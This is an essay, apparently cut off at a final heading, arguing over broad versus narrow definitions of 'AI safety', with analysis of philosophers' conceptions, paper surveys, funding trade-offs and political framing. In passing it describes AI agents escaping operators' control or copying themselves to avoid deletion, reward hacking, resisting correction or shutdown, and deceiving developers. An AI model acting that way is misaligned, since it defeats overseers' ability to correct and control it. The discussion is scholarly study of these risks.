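# Broad and narrow definitions of AI safety as a strategic choice

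## What "AI safety" can mean, and what is being chosen

AI safety is the field of research and policy that works to prevent harm from artificial intelligence systems. People in the field test models for dangerous abilities, study how they work inside, train them to refuse harmful requests and propose rules for the companies that build them. They disagree about which harms the field covers. The broad, or big-tent, definition includes all work to prevent or reduce AI harms, from biased lending to human extinction. The narrow definition includes only, or chiefly, work on catastrophic and existential risks from advanced AI. Catastrophic risk means very large-scale harm, such as mass deaths, and existential risk means human extinction or humanity's permanent loss of control over its future.

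*The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024), an article on the news site Semafor, presents both sides of the dispute over how broad the term should be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about AI for more than a decade, wanted separate names for the projects of keeping AI from killing everyone and getting banks' AI to lend fairly, because "it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently". Alondra Nelson, a professor at the Institute for Advanced Study who had led work on the White House Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, said that the field's founding work "always included a broad definition of safety", and that the people trying to change the term were those who wanted it narrower. To avoid the dispute, Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, an organisation long concerned with existential risk, suggested that anyone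 worried about deepfakes should just talk about deepfakes.

No dictionary can settle this. The useful question is strategic: which usage leads people to do more of the work that reduces risk?

### Three conceptions of the field

Two philosophers, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, separated three answers that people give, often without noticing that they differ.

Under what Harding and Kirk-Giannini call the Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems, however large the harms are and whenever they occur. This is the exact form of the broad definition, and they think it is the best concept of AI safety to have. It mostly excludes research on who may legitimately hold power over AI and work on justice for people whom an AI system has already hurt, because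 neither mainly aims to reduce harm.

Under the Catastrophic Conception, AI safety exclusively or primarily concerns catastrophic harms from future AI systems. Someone who thinks it exclusively concerns these harms will say that research on biased lending is not AI safety, while someone who thinks it primarily concerns them will count that research as a marginal part of the field.

The Engineering Conception treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that identifies hazards in built systems, estimates how likely each one is and recommends ways to reduce the risk. It combines the claim that safety engineering has distinctive methods with the claim that work counts as AI safety to the extent that it applies those methods to AI. Because this definition sorts work by method rather than subject, it fits neither side of the debate between broad and narrow definitions. It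 includes a test of a car's vision system but excludes a proposal to license models by the amount of computing used to train them. It also excludes a philosophical argument that intelligent machines would tend to seek power, even though the subject of that argument may be extinction.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini also observe that many researchers would endorse the first conception if asked but act on the second. They borrow a distinction from philosophy between the manifest concept, which people believe they are applying, and the operative concept, which determines what they count as AI safety. When they wrote, Wikipedia's article defined AI safety as preventing accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then described the field as particularly concerned with existential risk.

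### Harms, causes and methods

Behind the three conceptions lie three separate questions about where the limits fall: which harms count, which causes count, and which methods count.

Engineers had settled which harms safety covers before AI complicated the question. Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, defines AI safety as "Freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". Harm here means first of all damage to people's physical health, then to property, and more recently to psychological health and the environment. Habli calls discrimination, misinformation and threats to democratic institutions serious, but leaves open whether they belong under safety or the wider heading of responsible AI. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, describe how usage has since spread sideways to new kinds of harm, including systemic injustice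 and existential risk, and downwards to milder ones, such as lowered emotional wellbeing. To a safety engineer, then, human extinction and biased loans are both additions to the original list of harms.

AI harms can also be classified by cause. Fearnley and Habli summarise a scheme from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, that has four groups: accidents, misuse by bad actors, structural harms that come from changes to society, and upstream harms such as poor working conditions in the supply chain. The institute puts a self-driving car crash and a discriminatory hiring algorithm in the same group because both are unintended system failures, though a classification by type of harm would separate them. Intent also matters to engineers. Habli treats unintended harm as a safety accident and malicious harm as a security event, so much of what AI companies call safety, including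 the prevention of weapons misuse, would fall under security instead. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) adds a category between accident and malice, inappropriate deployment, for cases where someone deploys an immature system and its shortcomings harm users.

The broadest lists of safety methods now include work well outside the laboratory. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers four areas: assessing risk, building trustworthy systems, controlling systems after deployment, and making society resilient to the incidents that still occur. Some engineers prefer a much narrower scope. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue human goals and values, should not count as part of safety at all, because a system can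 do exactly what its builders intended and still hurt people. Most people who use the narrow definition of AI safety consider alignment central to it.

Six cases show how much the three conceptions differ. Each conception classifies projects rather than incidents, so the question in each case is whether work to prevent the harm counts as AI safety.

| Harm to prevent | Cause | Safety Conception | Catastrophic Conception | Engineering Conception |
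|---|---|---|---|---|
| A loan model is biased against a group | Accident, with social effects | Yes | No | Measuring and correcting error rates: yes. Debating what fairness requires: no |
| A self-driving car crashes | Accident | Yes | No | Yes, the textbook case |
| Someone makes a sexual deepfake of a real person | Misuse | Yes | No | Testing filters: yes. Drafting a criminal law: no |
| A chatbot encourages self-harm | Accident | Yes | No | Analysing and testing for the hazard: yes. Legislating an age limit: no |
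| A model helps someone build a bioweapon | Misuse | Yes | Yes | Testing for the capability: yes. Licensing developers: no |
| An agent escapes its operators' control | Accident | Yes | Yes, if it could lead to large-scale harm | Monitoring and shutdown: yes. Theory of why agents seek power: no |

Broad and narrow users therefore disagree about the first four cases and agree about the last two. But the "no" entries are less firm than they look, because a single technique often reduces several harms. The training that stops a chatbot from encouraging self-harm may also stop it from explaining how to culture a pathogen. On the Catastrophic Conception, such work counts as AI safety if researchers can argue that its lessons will apply to more capable systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini complain that only people who are already convinced bother to make that argument. The escaped agent is also a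 less clear case than it looks, since a program that copies itself to a rented server and does nothing further has harmed almost nobody. Narrow users still care about it as a small example of what they fear.

### Label, priorities and alliance

Most of the argument about the term "AI safety" conflates three decisions that people can make separately: what the label covers, what a research field, funder or company works on first, and who allies with whom politically.

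Albergotti argues against the broad term by drawing a conclusion about a word from a premise about an institution's workload. He asks readers to imagine the US workplace-safety regulator also having to prevent discrimination, retrain laid-off workers and cut carbon emissions. No agency has the capacity for all that, he writes, so the impacts of AI should probably not share one blanket term. But "health" covers everything from acne to plague, and no one infers that one clinic must treat both. Albergotti needs the further claim that officials will assign duties according to the label. That may be true, but it is a claim about how governments behave and needs evidence. One possible example is the newly created US AI Safety Institute, whose mandate, in his account, ran from nuclear weapons to privacy to workforce skills.

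A broad definition of AI safety can accompany narrow priorities. In its *AI Safety Summit introduction*, the UK Government noted that the term had no universally agreed definition and proposed the widest one available, the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI. It then focused the summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Scope also differs between documents. The *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review, covers malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, while the safety frameworks in which leading developers state when they will hold a model back mostly concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) found that most of these frameworks have no trigger for racial or other discrimination, with NVIDIA and Cohere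 as exceptions.

Even a narrow label does not guarantee matching priorities. Silva and Oduro had language models classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025, deliberately using the narrow definition of safety that governs those company frameworks. By that definition, safety papers grew from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Yet only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers (1.3%) were mainly about biological risk, tests for dangerous capabilities, deceptive behaviour by models, or methods for controlling a model that might be working against its operators. Nearly three quarters were about interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) or alignment training. The count of 28 surely understates the effort to prevent catastrophe, because many people take up interpretability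 out of fear of a deceptive superintelligence, and conference proceedings leave out much of what companies publish on their own sites. Still, most of the safety papers are about techniques that would be useful under almost any definition of AI safety.

Groups can form an alliance without agreeing on what AI safety means. *Contesting AI Safety*, an essay in Tech Policy Press, calls AI safety a "boundary object", a term from the sociology of science for something that lets different communities work together on a loose common understanding without agreeing what it means. The essay's example is President Biden's executive order on AI, where safety seems to cover civil rights, labour disruption and biosecurity. The vague word held a coalition together there, but a coalition could also form without a shared term. A group that calls its work "preventing extinction" and a group that campaigns against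 deepfakes could sign the same demand that developers be liable for harm, each for its own reasons and under its own name.

Separating these decisions also shows that settling the vocabulary would not end the dispute. Yudkowsky told Albergotti he guessed that people in the field of AI bias were broadening the term "in an effort to kill anti-extinction efforts". He is worried about priorities and expects a separate name for extinction work to help. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also worry about priorities, because a field's boundaries affect what researchers read, whom they work with and whom politicians consult. But they say outright that they object to any separate discipline for existential risk, whatever its name, so the change Yudkowsky wants would be a defeat for them.

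### Two histories of the term

Each side also claims to have come first. David Krueger, in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, writes as a long-standing member of the community that worries about extinction and as a founding research director of the UK's AI Safety Institute. He says that community took up the phrase "AI safety" around 2015 to make its concern respectable, by broadening it to include problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. His example is the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published in 2016. By his account, this partly worked, but it also brought in researchers who called themselves AI safety people and had no particular interest in extinction, so longer-standing members popularised "AI existential safety" to fight the dilution. He thinks "AI safety" has since become shorthand for the narrow meaning again, though it also covers a larger set of concerns.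 *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) gives a compatible history, from Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom to the technical agenda of *Concrete Problems*.

Nelson's history starts instead with academic researchers who studied whether algorithmic systems were safe, and with the trust and safety teams that technology companies set up to protect their users. She says the British government narrowed the term in 2023, when it announced a safety institute devoted to technical issues in future advanced systems, while the United States kept the older, wider sense. Her account conflicts with Krueger's less than it seems to, because he is tracing the phrase and she is tracing a body of work. He has the better evidence about the phrase. Albergotti also reports that for most of the preceding decade a small group worried about catastrophe used it, while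 people working on bias and surveillance regarded their work as an entirely separate field. Nelson is half right about the British government, which narrowed its priorities in 2023 but not its definition. Her stronger point, which she and the philosopher Seth Lazar had made in *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), is that the prevailing technical agenda could not by itself limit the dangers of advanced AI, and that only an approach that studies the technology together with the society around it could. That could be true regardless of who coined the phrase or when its meaning narrowed.

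If Krueger is right, people afraid of extinction have already made this choice once. They broadened the term to win respect, and within a few years some of them were promoting a narrower one to undo the effect. Their reasoning is still the first argument made for breadth, that scientists and officials who would dismiss talk of extinction will listen to people who also work on visible harms. But a term that also covers fairness and content moderation can attract political opponents. The second argument is that a bigger field attracts more funding and talent, some of which should reach work on extreme risks. The risk is that the newer problems take all of the increase and some of what extreme risks already had. The third argument is that a broad definition can bring in allies such as parents, artists and trade unions, who have votes and grievances that a few hundred specialists in catastrophe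 lack.

There are two arguments against a broad definition. First, companies have commercial reasons to control what their models do, such as reputation, customer trust and liability, and a broad definition lets them count that work as safety. Second, a policymaker who hears that safety spending has doubled, or that a model scored well on a safety test, may conclude that catastrophe has become less likely when only the model's everyday behavior has improved.

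## The argument for the widest definition

Respect, money and allies are side benefits of a broad definition. Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend it more directly, because they think a field concerned with every harm from AI will prevent more harm than one concerned with only some. Neither dismisses catastrophe, and in a Boston Globe op-ed of July 2023 they wrote about their worries over both AI's future and its present. The Center for AI Safety, which ties AI safety to the prevention of extinction, lists the op-ed on its page *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023*.

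### A definition built for a purpose

Harding and Kirk-Giannini use conceptual engineering, which the philosopher Herman Cappelen describes as "assessing and improving our representational devices". A conceptual engineer decides which purposes a concept should serve and then redesigns it to serve them, whereas a lexicographer reports how people already use a word. Feminist philosophers have used one branch of the method, ameliorative inquiry, to build accounts of gender that would help to free people from oppression. An opponent therefore has to show that Harding and Kirk-Giannini chose the wrong purposes, or that another definition serves those purposes better; showing that most researchers mean something narrower by "AI safety" would not refute them.

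Their argument runs as follows:

1. A good concept of AI safety serves two purposes. Purpose A is to explain what makes the field's typical research programmes parts of one field. Purpose B is to help reduce the harm that AI systems cause.
2. The Safety Conception, which admits any research aimed at reducing AI harm, serves purpose A better than the Catastrophic Conception or the Engineering Conception.
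3. It also serves purpose B better than either of them.
4. Any other narrower definition would share their faults, and a wider one would admit projects with no common aim.
5. So the Safety Conception is the best one available, and researchers who study social harms should work more closely with those who study catastrophe and have a place beside them in political debate.

Purpose B makes sense if a field's definition indirectly affects how much harm AI does, by influencing which projects come first and which experts governments consult. The third step of the argument depends on this effect.

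### Do small and large harms have the same causes?

AI safety includes both philosophical work on whether intelligent agents would have reasons to seek power and engineering work on detecting unusual inputs to a model. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that these belong to one field, despite having no obvious connection, because both aim to prevent harm from AI. They think the Catastrophic Conception explains the grouping less well. Most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models, and methods such as interpretability, or fine-tuning a model on people's preferences between its answers, have no special connection to catastrophe.

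That works against the claim that AI safety is exclusively about catastrophe. Someone who says it is primarily about catastrophe can reply that these methods belong to the field because they may help prevent one, and that their other uses are additional benefits. Scholars sometimes define the field broadly and then concentrate on part of it, as the UK Government did before its 2023 summit. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the field for philosophers, D'Alessandro and Kirk‐Giannini (2025) define AI safety as work on mitigating the harms that AI systems cause. The research directions they describe include interpretability and corrigibility, the study of how to ensure that powerful systems will not resist shutdown. This focus may reflect their decision to choose directions where philosophers have most to contribute.

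Harding and Kirk-Giannini's more interesting claim is that different harms can have the same cause. A language model produces both hate speech and instructions for making bombs, they write, because of the properties of its pre-training corpus, the huge collection of text from which it first learns to predict words. The corpus contains both abuse and chemistry, so the model can reproduce both, and developers can filter the corpus or the model's answers for either. They add that many catastrophic risks are larger versions of harms that other researchers already study. Their example is AI that permanently takes political power away from people by undermining democratic processes. This differs mainly in scale from manipulating a single election.

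The shared cause is real, but it doesn't imply a shared standard of success. If a filter blocks 99 of every 100 attempts to get a racial insult, it has removed about 99% of the harm. But at the same rate, someone who makes a few hundred varied attempts to get a working recipe for a pathogen will probably succeed, and one success could be enough for a mass killing. A team that has satisfactorily solved the first problem may still have most of the second left to solve.

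Other catastrophic risks have no full counterpart on a small scale. Reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its given objective while failing at what its designers wanted, is common in weak systems and usually does limited damage. A weak agent whose objective is to minimise complaints at a hospital might delete a few from a database, and the staff would notice and correct the objective. A far more capable agent might make it impossible for anyone to complain or to intervene. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a mathematical argument about objectives that score an agent by the outcomes it brings about, rather than by its actions (for instance, how closely they imitate a human's). Under conditions that the paper calls natural, virtually any outcome-based objective leads to catastrophe if the agent is capable enough, whether designers wrote the objective by hand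 or had a system learn it from data. Avoiding catastrophe then requires limits on capability. A theorem can't establish that the conditions hold for real systems. If they do, experience in repairing bad objectives for weak agents would not show anyone how to write a safe one for a strong agent.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) tries to distinguish formally between disappointing and catastrophic outcomes, which existing results on badly specified objectives usually don't separate. It uses two reference values. The baseline value is what people would have if nobody deployed the agent. The orthogonal value is the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. It is typically far lower than the baseline, because people have already changed the world for their own benefit and an unrelated course of events would not preserve those changes.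 On this account, catastrophic performance means undoing the benefits of past human activity. A researcher who measures only how far a system falls short of the best possible result could fail to distinguish a catastrophe from a disappointing outcome.

Loss of control has small versions, such as an agent that copies itself to another server before its operators delete it. But people regained control in every small version, and the large version is dangerous because they might not. Researchers try to get around this with proxies. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe one called sandwiching, which tests methods for supervising a model that knows more than its supervisor. The researchers choose a task at which the model is better than a layperson and worse than an expert. The layperson supervises the model with the method under test, and the expert then checks the results. If the method works,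 the researchers hope that it will also work on tasks for which no expert exists. They can't use the same test to check whether it will, and that is what matters for a superhuman system.

So the continuity claim is strong for misuse and political harm but weak for loss of control. This weakness doesn't defeat the argument under purpose A, because on the Safety Conception a common aim unites the field whatever the causes of the harms, just as medicine covers both cancer and broken legs. It matters more under purpose B, where Harding and Kirk-Giannini object that a focus on catastrophe wastes the lessons that carry over from one kind of harm to the other. That objection is weaker if fewer lessons carry over.

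### Who judges the merit of a project?

To compare definitions under purpose B, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities. In the Safe Scenario, the community ranks projects by how much harm from AI it expects each to prevent, and officials choose experts for their knowledge of how to prevent it. The Catastrophic Scenario is the same except that only catastrophic harm from future systems counts. In the Engineering Scenario, all harm counts, but the community prioritises only projects that use recognisable engineering methods, and officials consult engineers.

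Described this way, the Safe Scenario can hardly do worse than a narrower alternative. Let S be the set of all projects that might reduce AI harm, C the part of S that concerns catastrophe, and h(x) the harm that project x can be expected to prevent. The highest h(x) in S is at least as large as the highest h(x) in C, because everything in C is also in S. Someone who chooses from S therefore never does worse than someone who chooses from C, provided that both can tell which project is best. The argument relies entirely on the assumption that the community judges projects correctly, not on any fact about AI. The Safety Conception doesn't supply that judgement, because it defines which projects belong to the field but not how to rank them.

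Some of Harding and Kirk-Giannini's reasons for the widest definition don't depend on perfect judges. They expect researchers with a wider knowledge of society to bring new ideas about all the risks, including catastrophic ones. They worry about the gatekeeping that results when researchers must tie every experiment to future systems. They also think a narrow definition lets developers talk about safety while resisting effective regulation. But their answer to the fear of dilution does depend on the ranking. They say that work on catastrophe loses only its automatic priority in the Safe Scenario, and that it will still come first if it prevents more harm than other work.

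An invented example shows how much that answer assumes. A funder can fund one of two projects. Project A has a 90% chance of averting 100 units of harm, an expected value of 90 units. Project B has a 1% chance of averting 100,000 units, an expected value of 1,000. A perfect judge would pick B. A committee whose members sincerely accept the broad definition but distrust harms that are hard to measure might divide B's value by twenty, to 50 units, and pick A. The expected loss would be 910 units, even though nobody on the committee said that catastrophe was outside the field or unimportant. A funder who supports only work on catastrophe would have picked B without looking at A.

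That funder makes a mistake if B's backers have exaggerated. If the true chance of success is 0.05%, project B is worth 50 units, and the funder has given up 40 by ignoring A. The committee's discount, which looked like prejudice, is then exactly right, because dividing the claimed 1% by twenty gives the true 0.05%.

| True chance that B succeeds | Expected value of A | Expected value of B | Committee with the discount picks A | Catastrophe-only funder picks B |
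|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 1,000 | Loses 910 | Correct |
| 0.05% | 90 | 50 | Correct | Loses 40 |

B is the better project whenever its true chance exceeds 0.09%, because 0.09% of 100,000 is 90. The committee will choose it only when the claimed chance exceeds 1.8%. If claims are honest, the committee errs whenever the chance is between those two figures and can lose up to 1,710 units, while the catastrophe-only funder errs below 0.09% and can lose at most 90. This asymmetry depends on the invented numbers, and costs could reverse it. If B cost as much as twelve projects like A, spending the same money on projects like A would avert 1,080 units, and B would be the worse choice even if its chance were honestly stated as 1%.

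The comparison between a broad field and a narrow one therefore depends on which mistake funders are more likely to make. Harding and Kirk-Giannini offer no evidence about that, and two of their observations support opposite answers. They say that technical work on existing systems is much easier to do and assess than work on future ones. If so, a committee that rewards results it can check will tend to favour A, as people who fear dilution predict. Their worry about gatekeeping suggests the opposite mistake, since a field in which everyone already believes in catastrophe has few people who would challenge an inflated 1%. It is hard to see what evidence could distinguish 1% from 0.05% for an event that has never happened, so experience is unlikely to correct either kind of funder much.

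Harding and Kirk-Giannini also say, in parentheses, that they suspect work on catastrophe will turn out not to have more merit than other work. This makes their answer to the fear of dilution less reassuring, because they promise that all work will be judged fairly but expect that catastrophe research won't come out clearly ahead. If they are right about merit, money that moves from catastrophe to present harms is better used, and nobody should call the move a loss. If they are wrong, the judges in the Safe Scenario would discover the mistake only if they were as good as the scenario assumes. The two sides disagree here about probabilities and the size of harms, and a definition can't settle either.

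Kasirzadeh's *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* gives a reason for breadth that would hold even if some of the judging were bad. She argues that a wider view of safety can save lives now and, by building institutional capacity, better protect the distant future. A regulator that learns to inspect hiring software would have staff, legal powers and habits of enforcement before it had to inspect something more dangerous. On this view, project A has a benefit that isn't counted in the 90 units. The size of that benefit depends on whether an agency that has learned to investigate biased hiring can learn to investigate a model that deceives its developers. The doubts about continuity apply to institutions as well as to research.

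Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose practical changes as well as a change in vocabulary. They want researchers who study social harms to publish in the same venues as those who study catastrophic harms, and people who study toxic outputs to follow research on how models work internally. They want people who study deception by AI to draw on research into misinformation. They also think AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that safety funders should be open to projects whose applicants make no claim about catastrophe.

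Safety and ethics research are still largely separate. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller searched the proceedings of twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025 for typical safety and ethics terms, had a language model check the results, and kept 6,442 papers. Only 609 of these (9.5%) used terms from both lists. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp, and 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the camps. Individuals are less divided than those figures suggest, because 51% of these repeat authors had used terms from both lists at some point. Nine of the twelve conferences were general machine learning or language processing conferences, open to both kinds of paper, so a shared venue evidently isn't enough to make people work together, and it is uncertain whether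 a shared definition would do more.

Fearnley and Habli come closest to a published response, though they decline to say whether a wider meaning of safety is progress. They accept Harding and Kirk-Giannini's point about the practical effects of a field's boundaries, and they see one benefit that the philosophers don't mention. Developers in industries such as nuclear power write safety cases, structured arguments with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. As safety comes to cover more, a developer has to state which harms a safety case addresses, for whom, and with what trade-offs. On the other side, Fearnley and Habli quote John Tasioulas, who directs Oxford's institute for ethics in AI and complained that the declaration from the 2023 summit stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". They also think that some separation between fields helps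 people to assign responsibility and to see when one good conflicts with another. Monitoring every user's conversations might stop a bioweapons plot and would certainly invade privacy. Classing both effects as safety issues doesn't help anyone decide between them.

### What the broad definition leaves out

Kamala Harris advocated the broad definition before Harding and Kirk-Giannini wrote. She delivered *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023) in London on 1 November 2023, the day before she was due at the Bletchley Park summit. A White House note to reporters, preserved by the American Presidency Project (2023), lists defining AI safety as one of the speech's three goals. Harris began with two dangers that people call existential, cyberattacks on an unprecedented scale and bioweapons designed with AI. She then asked whether the harm was not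 also existential for a pensioner who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs, and a young father in prison because of biased facial recognition. She concluded that to define AI safety, "we must consider and address the full spectrum of AI risk".

Harris's spectrum didn't extend to the loss of human control over AI systems, the danger that many users of the narrow definition fear most. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would admit all her cases to the field and then rank the work on each by how much harm it could prevent. Harris went further, calling every case existential for its victim and saying that "we must manage all these dangers". She wasn't setting a budget, but a government that took her speech literally would have no way to choose between projects.

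In *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, Brian Chen (2023), policy director of the research institute Data & Society, urged people who work on present harms to resist this broad definition. He granted that the speech was smart politics, since it joined two camps under a single phrase, but he worried about the remedies that the phrase makes available. He drew a parallel from the political scientist Naomi Murakawa's account of the Truman administration, which promoted racial equality as a right to safety from "lawless violence", meaning white mobs. By Murakawa's account, this made the violence of police and prisons look legitimate so long as officials followed procedure, and reformers ended up modernising the police while the prison population grew enormously. Chen expects something similar with AI. Activists who object to constant surveillance at work, or to companies taking people's data and labour,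 will get audits, evaluations and reporting requirements from a safety policy.

This is only an analogy, and it would be more persuasive with evidence that the activists could have won deeper changes under another slogan. The mechanism is still plausible. For example, a warehouse might use cameras and software to time every movement its workers make. An auditor can check that the software is accurate, secure and no harsher on one racial group than another. Even after a clean audit, the workers may think that their employer should not have such power over them, and they have nobody to raise that objection with.

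Harding and Kirk-Giannini concede much of this, since their definition mostly leaves out work on legitimate power and on justice for people whom AI has already hurt. They add that people may value transparency as something owed to anyone subject to an important decision, even when it prevents no future harm. The definition also excludes work on how AI might improve human life, for instance through new forms of political representation. They explain in a footnote that safety research assumes that a certain outcome is harmful and that someone can measure whether it has occurred, so work that challenges either assumption often belongs elsewhere. They present these exclusions as proof that the Safety Conception isn't so broad as to be empty, and they allow a project to belong to several fields.

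The concession creates a problem for the third step of Harding and Kirk-Giannini's argument. They object to the Catastrophic Conception because any issue outside the field automatically loses priority and experts on it lose their place in political debate. Chen complains that the same will happen to questions of power under the Safety Conception. If boundaries have these effects, he has a point. But if projects outside the boundary can do well under another name, so can research on biased lending, and the case against a narrow definition becomes weaker.

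Victor Zhenyi Wang raises a milder objection in his Tech Policy Press essay. He directs most of his criticism at the existential framing, which treats humanity as a whole and so leaves unspecified who is at risk. He reads Harris's question about the woman and the deepfakes as challenging that framing by asking whose safety is at stake. He compares the White House Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights with SB 1047, a California bill about mass casualties and large financial damage, and notes that a model could meet either standard and fail the other. Wang wants to keep the word "safety" and leave its meaning open to dispute, with more public participation in decisions about AI, outright bans on some uses, and stronger employment law.

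His question also applies to the Safe Scenario, because a community can't rank projects by expected harm until it has decided how to weigh harm to one group against harm to another. The example of projects A and B assumed such a weighting when it counted harm in "units". Silva and Oduro reject the usual weighting. Drawing on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, they argue that anti-Blackness is itself catastrophic, and that the AI safety community fails to see this because its idea of catastrophe has roots in eugenics. An idea's origins don't show that it is wrong, and many people who fear extinction would say that they fear it on behalf of everyone. But a committee that accepted Silva and Oduro's weights could apply Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition exactly and arrive at priorities very different from those the two philosophers have in mind.

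## Does a broad term win respect or political enemies?

Some supporters of a broad definition care more about whether people who think extinction forecasts are science fiction will listen than about which concept is best. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) make this case most fully in *AI Safety for Everyone*. They name three possible drawbacks of tying AI safety to existential risk. Researchers who want safe systems but don't believe the forecasts may feel unwelcome, the public may conclude that safety only concerns extreme scenarios, and people who reject the forecasts may resist safety measures as well. They think a broader term that also covers ordinary engineering faults, such as a vision system that misreads road signs in fog, would reduce all three.

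Kasirzadeh put the same case to policymakers in her Tech Policy Press essay. She says lawmakers can write rules about observable failures without first deciding whether superintelligence is coming. People can agree that a self-driving car should obey the speed limit even if they may never agree on the probability of extinction. Her most important point for someone who mostly fears catastrophe is that visible short-term benefits "can legitimize and sustain long-term existential risk investments".

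Whether a broad definition of AI safety works depends on which measures people agree to. A speed limit for cars does nothing about a model that deceives its developers, but some of Kasirzadeh's proposals would help with both kinds of problem. These include a confidential database of near misses, copied from aviation, and investment in tools for inspecting a model's internal workings. A lawmaker who voted for the database because of faulty hospital software would also have created a place to report an agent that had evaded shutdown.

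### What 383 papers can show

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh wanted to know what safety researchers work on. They searched Web of Science and Scopus, two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research, finishing on 1 November 2023. A paper matched if its title, abstract or keywords contained a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word connected with a stage of a system's life, such as "model", "train" or "delete". This gave them 2,666 papers. They found another 117 by snowball sampling, following citations from 11 influential papers that included *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They then screened titles and abstracts, read the remaining papers in full, and rejected any that weren't mainly about AI, didn't give the need for safe AI as a motive, or applied only to one narrow domain. This left 383 papers, about one in seven.

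They sorted the risks in these papers into eight types, which the table gives from the most common to the least.

| Type of risk | What the papers study |
|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | A classifier makes mistakes because of mislabelled, corrupted or unusual data |
| Lack of monitoring | Nobody can see how a model reaches its answers, or whether it violates privacy |
| System misspecification | Developers misunderstand what a system is for, or can't retrain it fast enough when the requirements change |
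| Lack of control enforcement | An agent's goals differ from what people want |
| Unsafe exploration | An agent that learns by trial and error breaks a safety limit on the way |
| Adversarial attacks | Someone alters an input or poisons the training data |
| Non-stationary distributions | Conditions change after training and the system meets cases unlike those it learned from |
| Undesirable behaviour | An agent rewrites its own code, seizes its own reward signal or resists correction |

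The few papers that discuss extinction directly are in the last and smallest group. Some subjects that interest people who fear extinction are in other groups. Interpretability is under monitoring, and misaligned goals are under control enforcement.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also mapped which terms often appear together in titles and abstracts, and found four clusters. The largest contained words about the purposes of the research, such as trust, accountability, health and society. Another covered safe reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards while staying within set limits. A third covered supervised learning, mostly classifiers that learn from labelled examples, and the fourth covered adversarial attacks and defences. By Kasirzadeh's count, roughly two thirds of the papers propose or test a concrete remedy. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues the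 work that engineers have long done in aviation, medicine and nuclear power.

The search words partly explain this result. In machine learning, "robust" often describes a method that tolerates bad data, whether or not anyone's safety depends on it, so a search for the word will find many papers on noise and outliers, which turned out to be the most common type of risk. The list had no word for catastrophe, so a philosophy paper on extinction through superintelligence would have matched only if its title, abstract or keywords also contained a word such as "safe" or "alignment". The rule about motives should have removed some irrelevant papers, but applying it takes judgement.

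Using a broad search to measure a field's breadth is also somewhat circular. Someone who holds the narrow definition would say that most of the 383 papers are good work in a different field, and counting them could not prove otherwise.

The review also left out most preprints, papers posted online before or instead of peer review, except for influential ones that the snowball sampling picked up. It excluded everything on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, websites that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh describe as central for certain safety communities and where people who fear extinction do much of their writing. The review therefore can't show what share of safety researchers work on extinction, or how many of those who study interpretability do so because they fear extinction.

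Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, corrected some of this. They kept the 383 papers and added 1,397 from individual researchers and a list of 35 laboratories, including Anthropic, Redwood Research and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded. They compared these 1,780 safety papers with 1,770 from the two main AI ethics conferences, all collected by 9 July 2025. This time they described safety research as mainly anticipatory, concerned with risks from what AI systems are or may become able to do, and ethics research as concerned with injustice and tangible harms. The two studies asked different questions, and sampling from organisations known for safety work introduces the opposite bias. Still, the same two authors described a less ordinary field when more than three quarters of their safety papers came from the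 new sources. They again left out blog posts, which usually lack the data their methods need.

Neither study tests the legitimacy argument. A test might give legislators the same bill with two introductions, one about extinction and one about faulty software, and compare the votes. For now the evidence is mostly anecdotes, including two that Krueger tells in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*. His fellow research director at the UK's AI Safety Institute, Yarin Gal, called himself an AI safety researcher but not an existential safety researcher, so the broad term covered a senior scientist whom the narrow one would not have. More recently, another researcher, for whom the broad term had not made "safety" respectable, told Krueger that they did alignment, "not that crazy safety stuff".

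### From engineering faults to politics

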